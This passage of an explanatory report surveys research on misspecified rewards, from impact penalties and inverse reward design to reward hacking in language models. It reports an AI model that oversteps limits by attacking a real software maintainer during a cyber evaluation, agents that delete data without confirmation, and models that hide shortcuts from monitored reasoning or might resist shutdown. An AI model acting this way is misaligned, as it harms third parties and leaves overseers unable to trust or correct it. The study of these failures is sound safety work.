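| Attainability | Baseline | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a million | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21 megabytes |
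| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.3 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 0.3 terabytes |

Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the bound only about 70-fold, because the bracket grows with the logarithm of 1/q. Lowering attainability has a much stronger effect.

Marklund and colleagues argue that both factors are enormous in practice. In the coding example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Because any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of them, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. These figures are illustrative estimates, not measurements.

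A long record isn't enough to show that the bracket is large, because the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 7 bits, even if its full record fills a terabyte. Pointing to a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) were safe.

That could be true of all possible strings of data, since nearly all of them are gibberish. But an agent running a real grid can't produce most of those strings, because the equipment produces orderly logs whatever the agent does. The theorem assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what the designer values, but the environment already excludes many worthless outcomes, and people have shaped much of it to suit themselves.

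### Are outcomes independent?

It is easier to argue that attainability is tiny, but the argument depends on another assumption. Theorem 1 treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good tells us nothing about the others.

Suppose 40 visitors come to the floor robot's building, and each is equally likely to use the left or the right door, whatever the robot does. If a full record of the day includes their choices, no policy can produce a particular record with probability above 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the bound is about 0.3 terabytes. The bound is this large only because the theorem treats every combination of doors as a separate question about the owner's values, even though the owner doesn't care which doors people use.

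Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. In it, outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. If the grouping doesn't depend on the doors and the robot can always bring about an outcome in one particular group, p is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits.

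They then argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. In a deterministic environment where all outcomes within a group are equally attainable, the group is no more attainable than any one of its members. So if the factor was in the billions before grouping, it stays in the billions.

The door example doesn't meet that condition. In an environment without chance, the visitors' choices are fixed, so only one combination can occur. The other combinations in the same group are impossible, but the group itself is attainable. Grouping therefore helps a great deal when outcomes differ in details that the agent can't control and the designer doesn't care about. A complete record of the future contains many such details. The argument for a huge bound requires groups that differ in ways people care about and that are each very rarely attainable. Running a grid for years might produce such groups,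 but the paper doesn't show that it does.

Independence between groups is also a strong assumption. Someone who learns that the owner dislikes water damage in one room can apply this to every other room. Suppose the intended reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with 32 bits for each weight. Then 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, specify it, so designing a reward never requires more information about it than that. Explaining how to measure each feature would take more. Human values are presumably much harder to specify than this weighted sum but much more regular than a separate random value for every group. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

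Even a small bound does little to help a designer who has left something out, because the theorem measures how much information a reward carries, not whether the designer thought of the right things. The floor robot's reward lacked only one term, but a gigabyte of information about routes, speeds and missed corners would not have supplied it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works, with the designer giving feedback and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover rewards that change like this.

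### When a little optimization helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it weakly. The agent starts with an even mix of the best uninformed policies. It then maximizes λ times the expected designed reward, minus a penalty for departing from that mix, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. This multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × its expected designed reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

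Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that however few bits the designer can supply, there is a reward within that limit and a strength λ above zero that together give an average value higher than V₀. Limited optimization can therefore be better than doing nothing useful, even when full optimization of the same reward would be catastrophic. The theorem requires that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite and that the policies in the starting mix sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

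The proof builds a designed reward by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of the intended reward. When λ is small, the noise helps good and bad policies equally on average, so the scaled-down copy shifts the outcome towards the good ones. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right λ. It also shows only that some suitable reward exists, which may not be the one the designer has written.

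Unlike random noise, an omission can cause errors that all go in the same direction. The designed reward for the floor robot is too high by 5w² at every flow, so the error always favours more water. If the robot starts with an even mix of flows 2, 3 and 4, any λ above zero moves it towards 4 and makes the owner worse off, though gentle optimization limits the loss.

### Why the turning point is hard to find in advance

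Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point of a general-purpose AI system beforehand, so a designer can't plan to stop optimizing there. Such systems depart from the designer's goal both because the training objective doesn't fully capture it and because training never satisfies even that objective exactly, given finite data, limited computing power and networks that can represent only some behaviours. Maier and colleagues treat the whole gap between the measured objective and the goal as a single error.

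The effect of strong optimization depends on the tails of two distributions, meaning how common very large values of the goal and very large errors in the measured score are. Maier and colleagues base this on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang from 2024 and by Majka and El-Mhamdi from 2025. The results describe what happens when one keeps only the candidate systems with the highest measured scores and makes the cut-off ever stricter. If very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors, optimization stays useful. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation between the measured score and the goal may shrink to zero, so that further selection achieves nothing. In worse cases the correlation becomes negative, and further selection does harm, possibly without limit. The results cover particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues take them to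 suggest that the relative thickness of the tails matters most.

For example, suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. One candidate in a million also has a flaw that adds 100 points to its measured score. Among candidates that score above 30, the average quality is about 33, and only about one in 1,350 has the flaw. Among those that score above 80, practically all have the flaw, and the average quality is about 0.6. A designer who inspected 100 of the candidates that score above 30 would most likely find nothing wrong. The cut-off at which average quality starts to fall depends on errors too rare to show up in her sample.

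Maier and colleagues give the more general reason that the goal has no mathematical formula, so nobody can calculate the error or its tail. They also think a favourable tail is unlikely, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves unconstrained. This second claim is a judgement, and the papers they cite don't establish it for real AI systems.

However, people can sometimes observe whether a goal is being met even when they can't write a formula for it. The floor's owner can't write down everything that makes a floor look good, but she can see when the boards start to warp. If harm appears gradually and people can undo it, a designer can watch for the turning point and go back after passing it. She needs to know where it is in advance only if crossing it is irreversible or if nobody would notice.

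Maier and colleagues argue that crossing the turning point would be irreversible. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. On this view, a capable agent past the turning point would also resist correction. They say their conclusion about loss of control depends on this idea, and note that some researchers dispute that such convergence is inevitable. They see early signs of such behavior in several controlled experiments where AI models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or avoid being shut down.

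From this they conclude that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose systems. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity to prevent further optimization. The paper doesn't say where to set either limit. Developers can't confirm that a margin is wide enough if nobody can locate the turning point, and a margin that is too wide gives up benefits, as it did in the early-stopping experiments. A developer could still justify a strict limit by arguing that stopping too soon loses some performance while stopping too late could do permanent harm, but the strength of that argument depends on how strong the case is that the harm would be irreversible.

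## Experiments that fill in or protect what the reward left out

A designer can also let the robot optimize at full strength and address the omission instead. She can stop the robot from changing the things she didn't mention, or give it a way to infer what she would have wanted for them. Experiments with either approach also test whether the omission causes the harm. If it does, protecting the omitted quantity or supplying the missing preference should remove the harm, however hard the robot searches.

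### Holding everything else still

Proposition 2 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes the ideal form of protection. The designer sets the reward equal to her utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values, and the robot never changes those attributes. The reward then equals her utility in every state the robot visits, so any increase in reward is an equal increase in utility.

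This solves the omission problem completely, but it assumes that the designer has put the right weights on everything she did mention. It also rules out every trade between mentioned and unmentioned attributes, including ones she would welcome. In the recommender example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which uses the whole budget of 100. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, the system can't raise revenue or engagement, and utility stays at 16 when it could be 20. If those two had started at 6, with the rest of the budget unused, the system could have raised revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each, increasing utility from 14 to about 19.5.

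In Proposition 5 of the same paper, the designer recovers the lost trades by changing the reward between rounds. In each round she rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. If the attributes again start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, she might first reward revenue plus well-being. The robot moves both to 5, and utility rises to 18. She then rewards engagement plus diversity, the robot moves those to 5 as well, and utility reaches its maximum of 20.

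By then the designer has named all four attributes. If she never thinks of well-being, she can't reward it or tell the robot to hold it still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding impact on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Impact penalties try to do this without a list of the attributes.

### A box in a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that reflects what the researchers want. In the side-effects task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, but a box blocks its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. The hidden score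 subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to score well on the visible reward, but they pushed the box where no one could move it back in order to save a few steps. This supports the extremes claim on a very small scale. It isn't evidence for the omission claim, because the box moved throughout training and the researchers left it out of the reward on purpose.

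Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the same task to a simpler learning agent and added impact penalties. On their scale, 0 means a box ends up in the corner and 1 means the best possible behaviour. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with a penalty called relative reachability. The task reward was the same in both cases, so the penalty accounts for the difference, even though it doesn't mention boxes.

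Relative reachability charges the agent for closing off states of the world that would otherwise have stayed within reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x. The current state is s, and s′ is the baseline, a state that represents how things would have been without the agent's interference. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, and in the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of d.

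Suppose a room contains three vases, which the robot can break but not mend. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has eight possible states, since each vase is either whole or broken. From the baseline, with all three whole, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so d is 0.5. Breaking two raises d to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875.

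An older kind of penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Breaking the first vase incurs the full penalty, and breaking more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tested this penalty on the box task, and the agent still pushed the box into the corner. Even the careful route is irreversible in a strict sense, because after pushing the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it. Both routes incurred the full penalty, so the agent took the shorter one.

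The vase count also shows a weakness in relative reachability. Each additional broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that has to break a few vases anyway would have little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning those weights from human feedback. This would help, but someone would again have to indicate what matters.

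Their test also favored the penalties. They tried eight penalty sizes and kept the one with the best hidden score, but a designer who needs an impact penalty can't calculate that score.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the robot's starting state, which works as long as nothing else changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The robot only had to walk to a goal, and without a penalty it mostly left the sushi alone. Adding a relative reachability penalty with this baseline caused a side effect. The robot took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached again once the customer has eaten it.

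Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The robot then has no reason to interfere with the customer, but it has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the robot earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, it lifted the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation.

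Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Once the robot has rescued the vase, the baseline for later actions includes an intact vase. They also simulate the future after each action so that the penalty includes delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the robot puts it on the belt.

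This baseline also has problems. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores any lesser damage that the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilled coffee. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another counterexample. A robot has to open a door to leave for the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the stepwise penalty for opening the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. The paper recommends going back to a baseline in which the robot has done nothing since the start.

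Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the robot. People want the first and not the second, but a baseline that ignores their preferences can't distinguish the two.

Penalties may also fail to protect people's control over the agent. In a world where the agent could disable its own off switch, relative reachability did not prevent this when it penalized only lost options and compared outcomes with a baseline in which the agent never acted. Penalizing gained options as well did prevent it, but this also makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

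### What happens when the worlds grow

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in the vase. In environments without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues also set the size of the bonus more fairly, choosing the largest value that still let the agent do its task. A designer could do this without knowing the hidden score.

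They compared calculating the bonus exactly with approximating it using a small neural network, the version that might work in larger worlds. The last two worlds below are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can push boxes into positions from which it can't recover them.

| World | Side effects per episode, no bonus | Exact bonus | Approximate bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
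| Box in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact bonus removed every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could compute it. The practical approximation became less effective as the worlds grew, leaving 12 percent of the side effects in the simplest world and about 35 percent in the largest, which had only three boxes.

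### Treating the reward as evidence

Impact penalties protect everything, including things nobody cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use inverse reward design, which treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the design environment that she truly values.

Let θ̃ be the designed weights and θ the intended ones. Let F(θ̃) be the feature totals that the robot can expect in the design environment when it optimizes θ̃. The assumption is then

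P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·F(θ̃))

The product θ·F(θ̃) multiplies each intended weight by its feature total and adds up the results, so it is the intended reward that the designer gets by writing θ̃. The number β describes her skill. At zero she picks a reward at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over what she meant:

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β θ·F(θ̃)) / Z(θ)

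P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees the reward. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. The robot would have to solve a planning problem for each of those rewards to compute Z(θ) exactly, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one of their two approximations, the robot behaves as if the designer had given it β demonstrations of how to act in the design environment.

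Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target. One goes around the grass in 10 steps, and the other takes 8 steps and crosses 4 cells of grass. Each step loses a point, and each cell of grass loses another point if Alice dislikes grass. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her disliking grass and not minding it. The longer route is worth −10 to her either way, while the shorter one is worth −12 if she dislikes grass and −8 if she doesn't. She can write one of two rewards, one for each route, and she chooses the one that sends the robot around the grass. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.88 if she dislikes grass and 0.12 if she doesn't. The robot should therefore assign a probability of 0.88 to her disliking grass.

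The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's choice, because neither route has any. A lava weight of −10 or +10 is multiplied by zero on both routes, so it cancels. As long as the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, whatever weight she wrote.

Even if the robot is uncertain about the value of lava, it can still drive into it when it maximizes expected reward. Suppose it gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, and each step is worth −1. A new map offers an 8-step route over one lava cell or an 11-step route around it. The average lava weight is zero, so the robot compares −8 with −11 and takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is then −18 for the short route and −11 for the long one, so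 the robot goes around.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan looks safest even though the terrain stays the same. Of the three reference points in the paper, the best was the set of average feature values that the robot would have encountered in the design environment. With this reference point, when the robot is uncertain, it favours plans like those it would have followed in that environment. A baseline plays a similar role in an impact penalty.

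### Lavaland

The experiments take place in Lavaland, a grid with four kinds of terrain. The design map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, apart from the target. The test map is 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. In the easier version, the robot has a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. They show the results in a bar chart without exact numbers, but the robot that took its reward literally entered lava more often than the one using inverse reward design.

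A designer who has forgotten that lava exists would not give the robot a ready-made lava feature, so in the harder version the robot sees only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. The numbers vary at random around an average that depends on the terrain. The designer collects 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, and fits a linear formula that should give 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. On lava, whose numbers look different, the formula gives arbitrary results. The robot with inverse reward design still avoided lava, because many formulas that give the same values for the three familiar terrains give different values for lava, some of them very low.

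The results were much weaker when the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the reward to the labels. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives every lava cell one of those three labels. There is a fair chance that at least one lava cell on a map looks like a target, and the literal robot did worse as a result. Inverse reward design also did worse, because it has to recover its uncertainty through the classifier's labels. The designer makes this kind of omission before anyone writes a reward, when deciding which categories the robot can perceive.

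Lavaland fits the diagnosis closely. The designed reward works well on the design map, lava is the only important new feature, and the robot does less harm once it stops treating lava's absence from the reward as a sign that lava doesn't matter. However, the researchers built Lavaland so that omission would be the main fault. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the designed reward is right for the design environment, so it doesn't protect against side effects that the reward already encourages there.

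Also, the robot avoids lava because it is uncertain whether lava is bad, not because it has learned that it is. It would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason, so it might achieve very little in a world full of harmless novelties.

### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed a procedure for doing so. In its example, Alice uses a program to book flights. She wants a low price, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the program books one the next time.

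Overnight flights were on offer while Alice was testing, so the quantity she left out did vary. She missed the omission because the program already chose correctly without the penalty. Good behaviour in the design environment can hide an omission even when the omitted quantity varies there.

The remedy is to have her compare rewards that lead to inferior choices. The program asks her to choose between a reward that would make it book a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it book an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that she minds overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, even random ones, the program did better in new environments than one using ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved the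 results further.

Simulated designers answered all these questions according to the same model of designers that the program used. Real designers may find the comparisons confusing. The questions also concern behaviour in a single design environment, so no answer could reveal what Alice thinks of lava if that environment has none.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues infer the missing preferences from the state of the world instead of getting them from the designer. Their robot considers every sequence of actions by which a person, Alice, could have left a room in its current state. It assumes that Alice chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the others. It then looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely and adds them to the designed reward.

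For example, suppose six of the ten shortest routes through a room would break a vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it survives one trip with probability 0.4 and three trips with probability 0.064. If she cares, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase after three trips therefore favours the view that she cares by about 16 to 1.

Shah and colleagues compared four robots in six settings. One used only the designed reward. One received a penalty for any change in the room's features, one received a relative reachability penalty, and one used the researchers' method.

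| Setting | Designed reward alone | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no reward for picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery, in the task reward | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
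| The same train, not in the task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train setting, the robot penalized for changes broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The other penalty prevented this, since breaking a train is irreversible. Both penalties failed with the batteries because they penalize using one up. Shah and colleagues' method inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit the evidence almost equally well, but this mistake did no harm in this setting.

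The failure with the faraway vase, which Alice had no occasion to break, went away when the robot didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider that she might have come from the other side of the room, from which the shortest route goes through the vase. That made the intact vase count as evidence again, so the robot walked around it.

Results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been acting. When it overestimated this time, it became more confident about what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it became worse at finding tasks to do. If Alice had picked only two apples in 100 steps, for example, the robot would infer that she didn't care much about apples.

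The method can handle the batteries because it adds a preference, while the penalties only discourage change. It still requires a model of how the world works and a feature for broken vases that someone has written down. It can fill in a missing weight for a feature, but if the designer never thought of a quantity, the robot may have no way to measure it. Shah and colleagues also note that the method would miss people's need for oxygen in the air. People didn't put the oxygen there, so its presence is no evidence that they want it.

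### Tests with language-model agents

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2020, and all used simple simulated worlds. Two benchmarks from 2026 examine related problems in agents that run on language models and use software tools. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether an agent leaves correct work alone when a user wrongly says it is faulty. The benchmark has 365 tasks in six domains, and the agent cannot access the facts that would refute the user. The safe response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence. In the worst case, agents damaged the work in 60 percent of runs. A gate that relied on live signals cut the harm by 74 percent in replays.

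Like an impact penalty, the gate protects the existing state, and it worked in tasks much closer to real use than a grid with a box. But these agents did damage because a user misled them, not because a reward left something out, so the result doesn't test the diagnosis. Stronger models often damaged the work even after finding evidence in its favour, so having information about what to preserve evidently isn't enough to make an agent preserve it.

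*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in worlds where reading something can prevent them from making a change they need to make, and they can't undo this within the episode. According to the paper, recent evaluations of side effects in tool use focus on actions that change a system's state and treat an unnecessary read as a wasted step at most. An agent could therefore pass such an evaluation even if its reads left it unable to make a change it needed.

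## Whether the argument applies to learned rewards and language models

Omitting a variable might do less harm with language models. The floor designer wrote her reward as a formula, whereas developers of language models more often fit a reward to people's judgements, which could cover what a designer left out. Users then give the finished model its tasks in words. The model could also fill in omissions, because it was trained on a great deal of text about floors and can state that owners want them intact.

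### What comparisons leave open

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a network called a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual formula for the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only their difference matters. If the score is a weighted sum, any feature that has the same value in both answers cancels out, as water damage did in the building with the fixed pump. The choices then provide no information about that feature's weight.

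This can happen even when a feature varies widely across the data. Suppose the floor designer shows people pairs of recordings of the robot at work, and the pump runs at 2 in half the buildings and at 4 in the other half. If both recordings in a pair always come from the same building, people never get to choose between more water and less, however much they care about floorboards.

The reward model may still give water flow a weight, θ, by accident. On the new machine, the learned score is then 100 + (20 + θ)w, so the robot sets the flow to 10 if θ is above −20 and to 0 if θ is below −20. A hand-written reward that omits water has θ = 0, so it affects the flow only through a coupling, such as the extra area that water cleans. A learned reward with a nonzero θ can affect the flow directly, even on a floor where extra water cleans no more area.

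The accidental weight is unlikely to be purely random. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so a reward model that has learned that people dislike rudeness will probably also penalize a new kind of insult. But the training comparisons don't include that kind of insult, so developers can't use them to check whether it does.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that follow. First, a reward model may give the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a made-up one. Optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce. Second, strong optimization moves the language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. For those outputs, the score depends mostly on surface features that previously correlated with quality, such as length or an authoritative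 tone.

Developers often train models for mathematics and coding with an automatic checker instead, which compares the final answer with the correct one or runs a set of tests. This avoids errors in predicting human judgements, but the checker doesn't assess how the model reached its answer. A lucky guess with an invented derivation gets the same score as a correct answer with a sound argument.

The survey calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of compressing human values into a simple score. That seems too strong. Giving two behaviours the same score does harm only if one is worse and something leads the optimizer to it. The harm therefore depends on which details the score loses, and the total amount lost is a poor guide to that, as it was with the information bound of Marklund and colleagues. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimized model's outputs. If the recordings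 included a soaked floor next to a damp one, the judges would quickly show their preference. This works only for harm the judges can see, so they would miss slow rot under the boards, as the designer did.

### Staying close to the base model

Developers also limit how far training can move a model. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

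The first term is the average score of the outputs y. The second penalizes the new policy π for differing from a reference model π₀, usually the model before this stage of training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs. As with Marklund and colleagues' weakly optimizing agent, the best policy rescales the original probabilities, in this case by weighting each one by e^(r(y)/β). Unlike that agent, which starts from ignorant policies, a language model starts with probabilities learned from human writing.

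Suppose the floor robot begins by imitating careful cleaners. It uses a flow of 2 in 999 hours out of 1,000 and a flow of 10 in the remaining hour. Training then rewards area alone, which gives 140 points for a flow of 2 and 300 for a flow of 10.

| β | Share of hours at a flow of 10 | Owner's average points per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 118 |
| 40 | 5% | 103 |
| 20 | 75% | −120 |
| 10 | 99.99% | −200 |

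With a large β, the robot stays close to careful practice, so it largely avoids damaging the floor even though nobody mentioned floor damage. The penalty protects whatever the imitated cleaners protected, including things the designer never thought of. It resembles an impact penalty that uses a careful worker as its baseline instead of an idle robot. The careful worker is usually the better baseline because people want the floor mopped.

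The penalty depends on how unusual an action is in the reference model, not on how harmful it is. Making a one-in-a-thousand action certain incurs a penalty of β × 6.9, whether the action is telling a joke or deleting a database. The penalty for a useful new skill is also larger the rarer that skill was in the reference model. Developers who want large gains therefore have a reason to lower β, and in this example lowering it from 40 to 20 is enough to ruin the floor.

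### Can the model state the preference?

When a user gives a task in words, the model's knowledge might supply preferences the user left out. This depends on whether the model can state those preferences, whether its training rewarded acting on them, and whether it acts on them during the task.

The household benchmark of Xu and colleagues is mostly relevant to the first. GPT-5.5 planned far worse when given records of a user's past behaviour than when told the user's preference. When the model first wrote down what it thought the user wanted and then planned from that, its error fell from about 6 edits to 2.4.

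Writing the preference down therefore closed about three fifths of the gap, although it gave the model no new information about the user. The model's earlier plans had left out some of what it could have worked out from the records. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek's v4-pro improved by similar amounts.

Knowing the preference was not always enough. When the user cared about the order of several jobs, GPT-5.5 was still off by nearly 10 edits after the researchers told it the right order. The preferences tested were also one person's habits, such as which shelf the food goes on. A model can much more easily state that people want their floorboards intact, so the other two questions are more important for the preferences that matter most in Russell's argument.

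### Did training reward acting on it?

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested how well a small language model follows a written rule. Their simulated office assistant could manage a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Its instructions required the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. On one set of test tasks, the base model, Qwen3-4B, still made 94 deletions and sent messages without asking.

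The rule had been included, but the model had not been trained to act on it. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained it on examples of correct behaviour, and it learned to ask first when using the office tools. The habit carried over only partly to an online shop with tools the model had never seen, where irreversible actions included placing orders and issuing refunds. The model had apparently tied the habit to particular tool names. Labelling the irreversible tools in their descriptions helped only a little.

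Task success in the shop rose from 74 to 83 percent, so a developer who looked only at success would have missed the problem. The models had at most a few billion parameters, and larger ones may generalize better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail to follow a rule in cases its training examples did not cover, even when the rule appears in both the instructions and those examples.

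A reward may also depend on what a model writes about an action rather than on the action itself. Suppose a developer wants to discourage shortcuts, but the penalty applies only when the model's written reasoning mentions one. Before training, the model takes a shortcut in 50 of 100 runs and mentions it in 40 of those 50. After training, it might take a shortcut in 45 of 100 runs and mention it in only 10 of those 45.

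Taking a shortcut and writing about it mostly go together at first, so either could serve as a measure of the other. Once the penalty depends on the writing, the model can avoid it either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. The reward doesn't mention unreported shortcuts, but they affect it because they aren't penalized. In this example, unreported shortcuts rise from 10 runs to 35, while a developer who watches only the written reasoning sees shortcuts fall by three quarters.

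### Does the model act on what it can state?

The clearest evidence on the third question comes from a July cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it tried to reach the data through an unrelated software project on the real internet, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

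The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its mistake was factual, and better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs, they let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

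After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits in place, it still went on attacking in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues found concerning. But the explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas telling the model facts from which it could conclude that the attack was wrong had no measurable effect. As with the robot and the vase, a rule helps where more facts don't, but someone still has to think of the rule.

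Six of the seven models in the replay, all but Claude Opus 5.5, showed the same gap between their statements and their actions. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

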